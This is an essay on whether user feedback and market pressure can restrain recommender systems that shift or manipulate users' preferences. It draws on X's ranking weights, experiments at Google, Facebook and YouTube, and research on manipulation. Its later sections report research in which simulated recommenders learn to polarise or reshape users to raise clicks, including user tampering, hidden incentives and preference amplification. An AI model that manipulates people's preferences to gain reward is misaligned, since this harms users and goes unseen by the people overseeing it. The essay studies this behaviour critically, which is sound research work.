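# User feedback as a safeguard against manipulative recommender systems

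## How recommenders learn from users, and what it would take for users to restrain them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large collection of posts, videos, songs, products or other items. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, and they choose much of what online shops and streaming services show customers. Facebook ranks a personal feed for more than two billion people, according to its owner, Meta.

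A feed that chooses what people read and watch may also change what they believe and want. Some argue that users can keep this influence in check, because those who dislike a feed will complain, use it less or leave, and a firm that makes money from their attention has to respond. Others argue that users won't object to influence they haven't noticed, and that people whose preferences have changed will judge the feed by their new preferences. Both arguments depend on what the system does with users' clicks and complaints.

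### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank content by predicting engagement, which means whatever users do in the product that the firm can count, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found a standard engagement prediction algorithm in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter, now X, has published much more since then, which makes it the easiest case to follow.

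When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the software first gathers candidates. In the description that X (2026) released with its code, these come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a model retrieves because they match the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and muted keywords. For each post that remains, a second model estimates how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions. X's list of May 2026 has fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, sharing and following the author, but also tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The score of a post is a sum over those actions:

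score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights. The software sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August 2026 version, reports that the software starts with a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, and shows 35. Facebook's procedure is similar and uses over a hundred prediction models to produce what Meta calls a relevance score.

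This example compares two posts, using invented weights and probabilities. Post A is a friend's photographs from a walking holiday, and post B is a stranger's provocative claim about the local schools. The model predicts that the user is more likely to like A, more likely to reply to B, and slightly more likely to dismiss B.

| Predicted probability | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
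| Post A (photographs) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Post B (schools) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The system's ranking objective, the quantity it is built to maximise, is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a user's possible reactions to a post. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 2 and "not interested" −5. Post A, the photographs, scores 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.19, and Post B, the quarrel about schools, scores 0.08 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.18, so Post A ranks first. If the firm raises the weight of a reply to 2.5, Post A scores 0.20 and Post B 0.23, so Post B ranks first. If the firm then doubles the penalty for "not interested" to −10, Post A falls to 0.15 and Post B to 0.13, and Post A ranks first again. The user's behaviour is the same throughout. Users' behaviour supplies the probabilities, but the firm sets the weights and therefore decides how much an objection counts.

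X's ranking weights in August 2026, as listed by Social Media Today, were 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, against −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and that the sum doesn't count reports or likes the post has already received. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the sum without a very large weight. Still, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap offsets a rise of 8.6 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like.

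These weights change often. Narayanan noted that Twitter kept them outside the code because staff needed to adjust them frequently. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that in 2023 a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes. By August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth ten likes. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a weaker source because it is a user's running commentary on the releases, reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December 2026. This increase alone doesn't show that the firm was paying more attention to complaints, because the weight of a like also rose, to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 likes to about 79, though it rose relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

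### Three channels of feedback

Most of what a recommender receives from its users is implicit feedback, which is information the system takes from their behaviour without asking them, such as what they click, how long they watch and when they come back. Users supply it whenever they use the system, whether they mean to or not. The firm learns from it what people do when shown a given item. Economists call the preferences inferred from such behaviour "revealed preferences", and these may differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

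How much that matters depends on which behaviour the firm rewards. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently included no prediction of whether a user would pause over a post. Narayanan welcomed this, because a feed that rewards pausing will amplify material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. X has since added pausing to the formula. JOPR found a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

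Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately tells the system through ratings, settings, survey answers or a "not interested" button. It gives the firm a direct judgment, but only from users who choose to provide one. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. Facebook also asks users in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. Meta classes likes and comments as explicit signals too, but a like seems to fit better with implicit feedback, because the user means it for whoever posted, not for the ranking system.

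Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the industry has widely dropped systems built on users' ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well than behavioural data did. By that test, if a user rates a video poorly and then watches three more like it, the rating is wrong, even though the watching may have been the mistake.

The remaining channel is market feedback, the pressure on a firm when users leave, use the product less or choose a rival. A firm has strong reason to care about this because its income depends on it, but it can't tell from a departure why the user left. Someone who quits because the feed made them anxious and someone who quits because the app drained their battery are both counted as one fewer active user.

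### Preference shifts and manipulation

The central harm in the dispute is preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the recommender's selections. Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something".

A shift in what a person wants differs from a change in belief and from the discovery of a taste. A cyclist who reads that a certain helmet splits on impact will stop wanting it, but only her belief about that helmet has changed, not what she wants from a helmet. A man who hears Malian guitar music for the first time and loves it at once has discovered a taste he already had. But someone who would once have found hour-long tirades about celebrities tedious and who, after months of them, looks forward to the next has come to want something different. The boundary between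 discovering a taste and acquiring one is blurry, since many tastes grow with exposure. Behavioural records do little to distinguish these cases, because all three people click on different things than before. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that once a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to act in ways that raise its score.

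A recommender can change people in ways that are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed, and people also change without one. For these reasons, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that harm can't be measured by how far a person has moved from their starting point. One would have to compare the user with the person they would have become without the recommender, which can't be observed.

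Ashton and Franklin propose deciding which preference shifts are welcome by asking what users want to want. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including the ways in which one is willing to let them change. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, having concluded that they are missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that brought this about would have shifted a preference in a way its user wanted. Franklin and colleagues use a separate term, "preference-change preference", for preferences about how the change happens, because a person may be glad of where they ended up and still resent how they got there. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might shift meta-preferences too, though these are probably steadier than ordinary likes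 and dislikes.

Manipulation is narrower than preference shift, and writers disagree about where it begins. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, define it as deliberate and hidden influence on a person's decisions that seeks out and exploits weak points in how that person decides. On their account, being hidden distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and threats. A persuader makes a case that the listener can see and reject, and someone making a threat wants the victim to see it. Manipulation bypasses the victim's judgement, so they can neither consent to it nor resist it.

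This fits people better than it fits software. A ranking model has no schemes in the ordinary sense, and its designers may have wanted nothing beyond more watch time. Carroll and colleagues therefore work with four marks, each of which a system can show to some degree:

- **Incentive.** Influencing the user raises the reward that the system receives in training. This proves little alone, because a system may never find the behaviour that would pay.
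- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning around its effect on the user. A possible test is to alter how its outputs affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts, but outsiders seldom have the access they would need.
- **Covertness.** The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users is an unreliable check, since many have mistaken ideas of how a feed works and the question itself invites a yes.
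- **Harm.** The user ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some apparent manipulation does good: making organ donation the default exploits people's inertia and greatly increases registrations.

Carroll and colleagues find no consensus on a definition of manipulation, and they do not claim that the four elements of their scheme add up to one. Under their scheme, a system can be manipulative even if no human meant it to be, which the definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum does not easily allow.

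The definition of manipulation matters for feedback. If influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, users cannot object to it while it lasts, which partly settles whether feedback can work before anyone looks at evidence. Ashton and Franklin reject this requirement. Following the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, they hold that manipulation can succeed on a person who knows about it and understands how it works. That seems right, since plenty of people can explain what autoplay is for and still watch the next episode. The word is more useful if it covers influence that works covertly or through a person's weaknesses, which leaves open whether the victims notice.

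### Five conditions

Noticing would not be enough in any case. For users' feedback to restrain a harmful recommender, five things have to hold:

1. The user perceives the effect.
2. The user judges it by a standard that the recommender has not moved.
3. The user acts on that judgement.
4. The system interprets the act as the user meant it.
5. The firm gains by responding.

Suppose that over a year a feed has drawn a football fan into betting. For his feedback to restrain the feed, he first has to notice that he bets more than he used to, and to complain about the feed specifically, he has to connect the change with it. He also has to think the change is bad, which he may not if the same videos have taught him that serious fans bet. Then he has to act while the next video is already playing. If he objects by writing a furious reply under a tipster's post, a system with weights like X's may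 respond by showing him more tipsters, because it weights a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like. Even if all of this goes well, the firm must still find that it benefits more from keeping him contented than from keeping him absorbed.

A failure at any one of these points is enough to stop users from restraining the recommender, although the three channels depend on each point to different degrees. Market feedback can work even when the user's perception is vague, since someone who feels worse after using an app may use it less without knowing why. The firm then has to guess the reason. Implicit feedback requires no judgement from the user, so it conveys none. Explicit feedback conveys the most meaning but also requires the most from the user.

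The conditions also fail much more readily for some harms than for others. Spam meets all five easily, because users can see it and don't come to like it, and a firm that lets it pile up loses business. A slow change in what people want is most likely to fail the conditions on perception and the standard of judgement. Evidence that platforms remove spam is therefore weak evidence that they would correct such a change.

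There are four main views on whether user feedback can restrain manipulative recommenders. The first is that feedback is enough, because enough users will notice and object or leave that competition will restrain the platforms. The second is that feedback fails. Those who hold this view usually dispute the first two conditions, arguing that a system that shapes users' preferences also shapes how they judge it. The third is that feedback can be redesigned so that people can see what a feed is doing and give it better information than clicks. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a recent attempt, MySky, as a feed for the social network Bluesky whose workings users can inspect and change. The fourth is that the restraint has to come from outside rules, which can apply even if no user complains. For example, the European Union's Digital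 Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create.

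## The case that users and competition will correct recommenders

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff attacks technology companies for gathering data about people to predict and steer what they do. One reviewer, who disagreed with much of the book, was more optimistic about recommenders. The reviewer argued that firms optimise views and likes because these are easy to count. Working out what people really want is harder, so it isn't surprising that firms haven't managed it yet. The reviewer expected that as firms get better at this, users will favour the products that give them the best experience.

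On this view, a feed that keeps people up watching videos they regret is an unfinished product, like an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they repeated a word. Once one firm offers a feed that people are glad to have used, its rivals lose users until they copy it, so the improvement spreads even if nobody at these firms is benevolent.

### Why better feeds should win

The reviewer conceded that some feeds are worryingly addictive and that TikTok's recommendations are alarmingly powerful, but disagreed with Zuboff about where the harm lies. She objects to the prediction itself, which in her view violates a person's "right to the future tense". The reviewer replied that how closely a product predicts people is a poor guide to whether it harms them. A sleep tracker predicts its owner's behaviour in great detail and gives the owner more control over it. Universal Paperclips,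 a game without graphics, is extremely addictive and uses no information about who is playing. The slot-machine trick of rewarding people at irregular intervals doesn't need much personal data either. If the reviewer is right, a ban on personalisation would miss many of the products that most weaken people's control over their lives, and would spoil some that strengthen it.

Users also get a great deal in exchange for their data. Advertising pays for free maps, email and video, which the reviewer would have paid thousands of dollars to keep. This is a good reply to the charge that firms simply take from their users. It gives less support to the claim that users will discipline firms, because someone who values a service that highly will put up with a lot before leaving it.

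Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that if people return to a product for months or years, they are probably getting something out of it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had run experiments that kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent substantially less time on the service and returned less often. So ranking does bring people back, but it is harder to tell from these figures whether they come back because they are better off.

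### Why better feeds do not exist yet

If a feed that served people better would also win the market, some company should have built it by now. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon call a recommender "aligned" to the extent that it fits its users' values, including what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They apply the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that competition leaves no large and obvious profits unclaimed, and conclude that at least one of three things must be true: aligned recommenders are not worth much money, they are extremely difficult and expensive to build, or the method for building them is a public good. In the third case, one firm would pay to develop the method and every rival could copy it, so each firm waits for another to go first.

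Vendrov and Nixon think the answer is partly difficulty and partly the public-good problem. They compare aligned recommenders to AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning the standard way to classify images. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested heavily as soon as it worked. Similarly, they expect technology companies and investors to invest heavily in aligned recommenders once there is enough evidence that alignment is practical and profitable. On this model, aligned recommenders are inevitable, and outside research can only make them arrive sooner. Vendrov and Nixon's median guess is that ten to thirty people working for three to five years would bring them three years closer.

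They estimate about a 30% chance that their model is wrong in a way that dramatically undermines the analysis. Their open questions include why aligned recommenders might never emerge.

They pass too quickly over the possibility that alignment doesn't pay, and this is the weakest step in their argument. A feed that let people find what they came for in ten minutes instead of forty would be very valuable to them, but an advertising-funded firm would lose three-quarters of the time it sells. The firm would gain only if those people visited more often, or stayed for more years, than they otherwise would. The economic argument therefore depends on whether users whom a firm treats better eventually bring in more revenue than it gave up at the start.

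A recent trial on the social network Bluesky suggests that the initial sacrifice can be small. Northwestern University (2026) reports that diversifying people's feeds cut their exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. The trial lasted only two months, and Bluesky's users lean left. Equal enjoyment also gives a firm no reason to switch. Evidence that treating users better pays comes from firms' own experiments.

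### Google's search advertisements

Google documented its case unusually well. A search engine that shows more ads earns more that day, but over the following months, people who keep seeing useless ads stop clicking on them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness. They use "sightedness" for the opposite change, in which good ads make people more willing to click.

Firms usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly show some users version A and others version B and compare the two groups. Ads blindness develops too slowly to measure in a test that lasts days. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. After three months, the groups click at different rates both because they are looking at different pages and because the people themselves have changed.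 The first effect is usually much larger, and it drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this drift with statistics.

Google instead changed the experiment so that both groups saw the same pages at the end. Any remaining gap then had to come from what people had learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group has seen extra advertisements for three months. When both groups are then shown identical pages, the ordinary group makes 100 clicks per thousand searches and the other group makes 97, so the extra advertisements have taught that group to click 3% less.

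This measurement arrives only when the test is over. To watch the learning as it happened, the researchers added another set of people who saw version B, chosen afresh each day from a large pool that almost always saw version A. On any given day, the long-standing B group and the one-day B group saw the same thing, but only the first had weeks of experience with it. The difference between them was the learning so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

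change after t days ≈ final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

Here r is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. If r were 0.02 per day (also an invented figure), a two-week test would measure about a quarter of the eventual change, and a three-month test would measure more than four-fifths.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that users learned to ignore advertisements or pay attention to them depending on how relevant earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages they linked to were. Google responded by changing its advertising auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking, and over two years it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut benefited both users and the business.

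This case easily met four of the five conditions for user feedback to work. Users could see the advertisements that annoyed them. They judged them by what they had searched for, which the advertisements were unlikely to change. Someone who needs a plumber in Leeds will not want one in Lyon because of an advertisement. Users could object effortlessly by not clicking, and Google could make money by responding. The fifth condition, that the system interpret the lack of a click correctly, was not met until the researchers found a way to tell whether the page was bad or the user had given up on advertisements.

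The case also strengthens the optimistic view. Google could detect that users were becoming blind to advertisements by comparing large groups, so no user had to notice the change. Comparisons like this may reveal other slow effects that no individual can see. An optimist can therefore rely on firms' experiments to detect many of these effects, without claiming that ordinary people are alert to what a feed does to them.

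That substitute has limits. Google was measuring how to keep people willing to click, which for search advertisements meant showing better ones. The firm could use the same method to find a slow change in users that raises revenue but harms them, and it would have the same reason to pursue it. The method is also slow, since each observation in the researchers' model took about three months to collect. The model left out changes to page design, whose effects the researchers found much harder to understand. Despite its devotion to experiments, Google had also been showing phone users far more advertisements than was good for its own business, which counts a little against the view that markets are efficient.

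### Facebook's notifications

When Facebook tested sending fewer notifications, there appeared to be a trade-off between keeping people satisfied and keeping them active. Staff suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually increase usage, so they ran the test for a year, sending each person only the few notifications they expected that person to rate most highly in a survey. Usage fell at first, then slowly recovered, and ended higher than among people who received the normal volume. Five of the staff described the test in a post that *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes, and their first lesson for other firms was that very long experiments can give different results from short ones.

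If Facebook had stopped its experiment after a few weeks, it would have concluded that interrupting people was good for business. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that many platform experiments last only days or weeks, that investors want to see growth every quarter, and that a change that raises satisfaction over a year can look like a failure in its first month. A firm can therefore fail to discover that treating its users better would benefit it financially.

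Meta has kept cutting the number of notifications Instagram sends. According to Meta (2022), its engineers stopped choosing notifications only by how likely people were to click them and began targeting those that would most change what people did. They sent substantially fewer, and engagement did not decline. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further reduction, made by penalising repetitive notifications, that also raised the click-through rate (the share of notifications that people open). This rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. If someone gets ten notifications and opens two, removing four of the ignored ones raises the rate from 20% to 33%, though the person still opens two.

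Notifications easily meet the conditions on perception, judgement and action. People notice when a phone buzzes, few of them come to like it, and they can switch it off. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook predicts how likely each person is to turn off push notifications, so the risk that people will object can restrain the system before they do. But the firm understood users' reaction correctly, and profited from it, only because it waited a year. It also still aimed to increase use of the app. By the standard Instagram adopted in 2022, a notification that draws back someone who has been trying to stay away is one of the most effective it can send.

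### YouTube's changing measures

There is less public evidence about feeds, which are more central to recommenders, than about advertisements and notifications, but some of it shows the same delayed reversal. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a feed with fewer adjustments to demote low-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

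YouTube has gone further and changed what it measures. In 2008 its home page ranked videos by popularity. It later relied on clicks, until staff realised in 2011 that a click didn't mean anyone had watched the video. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights, clicks on a promising thumbnail and gets somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change and reported that more users stayed in the long run.

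Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people can spend hours on videos they do not value. Cristos Goodrow, who has spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and has trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Arab News reported that the engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

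YouTube also tested demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. This is probably the best example for the optimists, because it concerns what the feed recommends and the firm gained by showing people less of something they clicked on.

The misleading tennis video meets all five conditions once YouTube counts watch time. The fan notices the problem within seconds, still wants the highlights, and closes the video. The system correctly counts this as a rejection, and YouTube benefits from acting on it. Late-night viewing is a harder case. The viewer may well regret it, but a system that counts hours treats the watching as approval. Asking for a rating corrects that error, at least for viewers who answer. It doesn't ensure that users meet the condition of judging by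 a standard the recommender hasn't shifted, since a viewer whose tastes the feed has changed can sincerely give five stars.

YouTube accepts that satisfaction isn't always a good guide. Some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend them. For news and information, it uses the judgements of trained human evaluators to override clicks, ratings and watch time. It also has a commercial reason not to recommend flat-Earth videos and similar material, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. This is market pressure, but it comes from advertisers, who may not share viewers' interests.

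### What platforms optimise now

Surveys have spread since YouTube adopted them. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were using models that predict how users would answer questions about individual posts. Several said that at least one such model was associated with people staying on the platform longer, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. This spread looks like the beginning of the adoption that Vendrov and Nixon forecast. The predictions are still crude. On one platform, the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers was about 0.2, so the model accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in users' answers.

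YouTube now describes its goals almost exactly as the optimists would hope. Its guidance for creators says it aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, told creators that the company tries to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. In September 2026 he said that the system aims for long-term value for the user. He said that no single metric captures this value, and that YouTube judges it by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* notes that he offered no supporting data and that the interviewer was a YouTube employee, speaking with him on the company's channel. Three months earlier, YouTube had replaced the dislike button on Shorts,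 its short-video feed, with a heart, which left viewers with one fewer way to object.

Other platforms describe their recommenders in more traditional terms. Moehring and colleagues found that TikTok's two key metrics were time spent and whether people keep coming back (retention), while Facebook, Instagram and X ranked posts by predicted user reactions. EU law requires large platforms to explain how their recommenders work, but none of the disclosures Moehring and colleagues examined showed how the company judges the success of its recommender or the team that builds it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether employees' bonuses depend on a stated goal such as long-term satisfaction.

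Retention is a better target than clicks, since it penalises a feed that exhausts people or wastes their time. But it doesn't separate people who return because they are glad they came from those who return because they find it hard to stop. Surveys can ask users about this directly, but the answers change little when the ranking changes. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, a 2018 test found that the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document that described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A firm therefore has good practical reasons to rely on how much people use the product, even though usage data won't reveal the harm done by a feed that people keep using.

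## The case that a system which shapes preferences escapes its users' feedback

The review of Zuboff's book appeared on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, where some readers rejected the review's forecast that users would come to favour the products that serve them best. One replied that most people already trust advertisements too much and underestimate their effect, and asked why people should become better judges as advertisements get better at influencing them. Others doubted that people can tell what their "best experience" is, or pointed out that shareholders may earn more from a product that exploits its users' weaknesses.

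Users learned to ignore bad advertisements in Google's search results without having to judge how advertising affected them, which partly answers the point about judgement. But the advertisements did not change what people wanted, so a useless one could still disappoint them. If a feed changes what people want, they may never be disappointed, and a firm that measures their satisfaction for years will find that they are satisfied.

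### Why a predictable user is worth more

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system built to maximise clicks can do better by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by finding out what they like and showing it to them. Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes the passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

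Suppose someone wants cooking videos on half her evenings and football on the other half, with no pattern that the system can detect. If it can offer only one video each evening, it will guess wrong half the time. If she came to want football every evening, it would always guess right. The firm gains from this predictability only if she clicks, since a user who predictably ignored every video would earn it nothing.

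Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the system learns to push users towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave like this but doubts that today's systems do, because making people more predictable is hard and any gain would probably be tiny compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. Introducing someone to a YouTube channel also makes their next clicks easier to predict, without changing what they want.

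### The user as part of what the system changes

The formal version of Russell's argument comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The software takes actions, receives a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The standard model describes the state of the world, the actions available, how each action changes the state, and the reward. For a recommender, an action is showing a post, and the reward is usually a click or other engagement.

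Engineers typically describe a user's state by recent behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses two students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her unrecorded interests affect her next click, and what she reads may change those interests.

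Let θₜ stand for the user's preferences at step t, and aₜ for the post that the system shows. The system tries to maximise

expected clicks = Σ P(click on aₜ, given θₜ)

and θₜ₊₁ depends on both θₜ and aₜ. Each recommendation therefore affects the total in two ways, through the click it may get now and through its effect on the preferences behind later clicks. Nothing in the sum distinguishes serving a preference from changing it. For this reason, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that systems trained to maximise reward over a long period have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

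An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user clicks on calm videos with probability 0.5 and on angry ones with probability 0.4. Each angry video she sees adds 0.02 to her chance of clicking on the next angry one, up to a limit of 0.8. Calm videos change neither probability. A feed of 100 calm videos gets 50 clicks on average. A feed of angry videos gets fewer clicks at first but catches up after eleven videos, when both feeds average 5.5 clicks. From the twenty-first video on, her chance of clicking is 0.8, and over 100 videos the angry feed averages about 76 clicks. A system that plans at least twelve videos ahead to maximize clicks will choose the angry feed from the start.

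The same thing can happen without planning. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click would begin with calm videos and might never show anything else. But recommenders also try out other material to learn what people like. After six exploratory angry videos, the user's chance of clicking on another is 0.52, against 0.5 for a calm one. A system that estimates these chances accurately will now show her angry videos, even though it still considers only the next click. Showing the six exploratory videos instead of calm ones loses an average of 0.3 clicks in total.

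*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a similar process can begin on a real platform. A campaign boosts one kind of video for a limited time, but users' responses enter the recommender's training data and can affect what it shows after the campaign ends. In that account, the recommender may only be correcting its underestimate of an existing interest, whereas the user in the example has acquired a new one.

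If her chance of clicking measures how much she likes a video, the angry feed is worth 40 by the preferences she started with, ten less than the calm feed. But if the firm asks her afterwards, she will sincerely rate the angry videos higher. Her clicks match her ratings, and she has no reason to complain or leave. The system's estimate of her current preferences is correct, and the firm profits by showing her more angry videos. Only one of the five conditions for feedback to work fails here, the condition that users judge by a standard the recommender hasn't changed.

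People can endorse a view that somebody else has planted. Franklin (2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which the researchers secretly changed participants' recorded answers. Participants often altered their views to match the false record. This makes a user's sincere rating weaker evidence that the preference behind it is their own, though it doesn't show that a feed can change views in the same way.

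### Systems that learned to change simulated users

A system may have an incentive to change its users and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive "hidden" if the system would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own incoming data. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away.

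Researchers tested for hidden incentives with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating costs half a point in the current round but adds one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages zero, while one that always defects loses half a point per round. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current round's score, so they ought to defect, and ordinary learners did. They then tried population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The selection process favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier cooperation, even though none had a long-term goal.

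A firm may train a ranking model only to predict a user's next reaction, then compare several versions for months and keep the one that retains the most users. By analogy with the game, this selection could favour a version that changes people, even though nobody designed it to. Facebook used this kind of selection in the long experiments that led it to send fewer notifications.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded about 60%. Below that, population-based training changed interests less than ordinary training did, which suggests that better recommenders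 may be more prone to the problem. The simulation assumed that reading articles changes users' interests, so the result concerns how training methods exploit such changes and is not evidence that real readers change in this way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a system designed to plan ahead. They define "user tampering" as learning to act differently, in at least some situation, from how the system would have learned to act if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. Such a difference means the system is exploiting its influence on users.

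Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on research on polarisation, they assumed that people who see material from the opposing side become more attached to their own. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on articles from each of the other two sources.

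The system learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics, and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It kept to centrist articles with the centrist, whom it could not polarise. The strategy also worked on simulated users that were not used in training.

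A much cruder system earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a firm that ruled out manipulative strategies might lose very little.

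Drift can grow even when a system neither plans nor competes with others. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook, models a recommender that simply updates its picture of the user after each reaction. The model assumes that people come to like an item slightly more if they already lean towards it, and slightly less if they lean away. The paper proves that, under this assumption, the only possible balance between the system and the user is one where the user has no leanings at all, and that the slightest leaning upsets it. Each round strengthens the leanings in the system's picture of the user, so somebody mildly curious about objectionable videos could end up seeking them out.

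### What the argument needs

The angry-video example depends heavily on its numbers. If the user's chance of clicking on angry videos could never exceed 0.45, the angry feed would always get fewer clicks than the calm one. If each calm video undid the effect of one angry video, occasional experiments would have no lasting effect. If each angry video raised the chance of a click by only 0.001, the angry feed would get about 45 clicks from 100 videos and would need 201 videos to match the calm feed's total. An angry video might also make the next one less appealing, because people tire of things.

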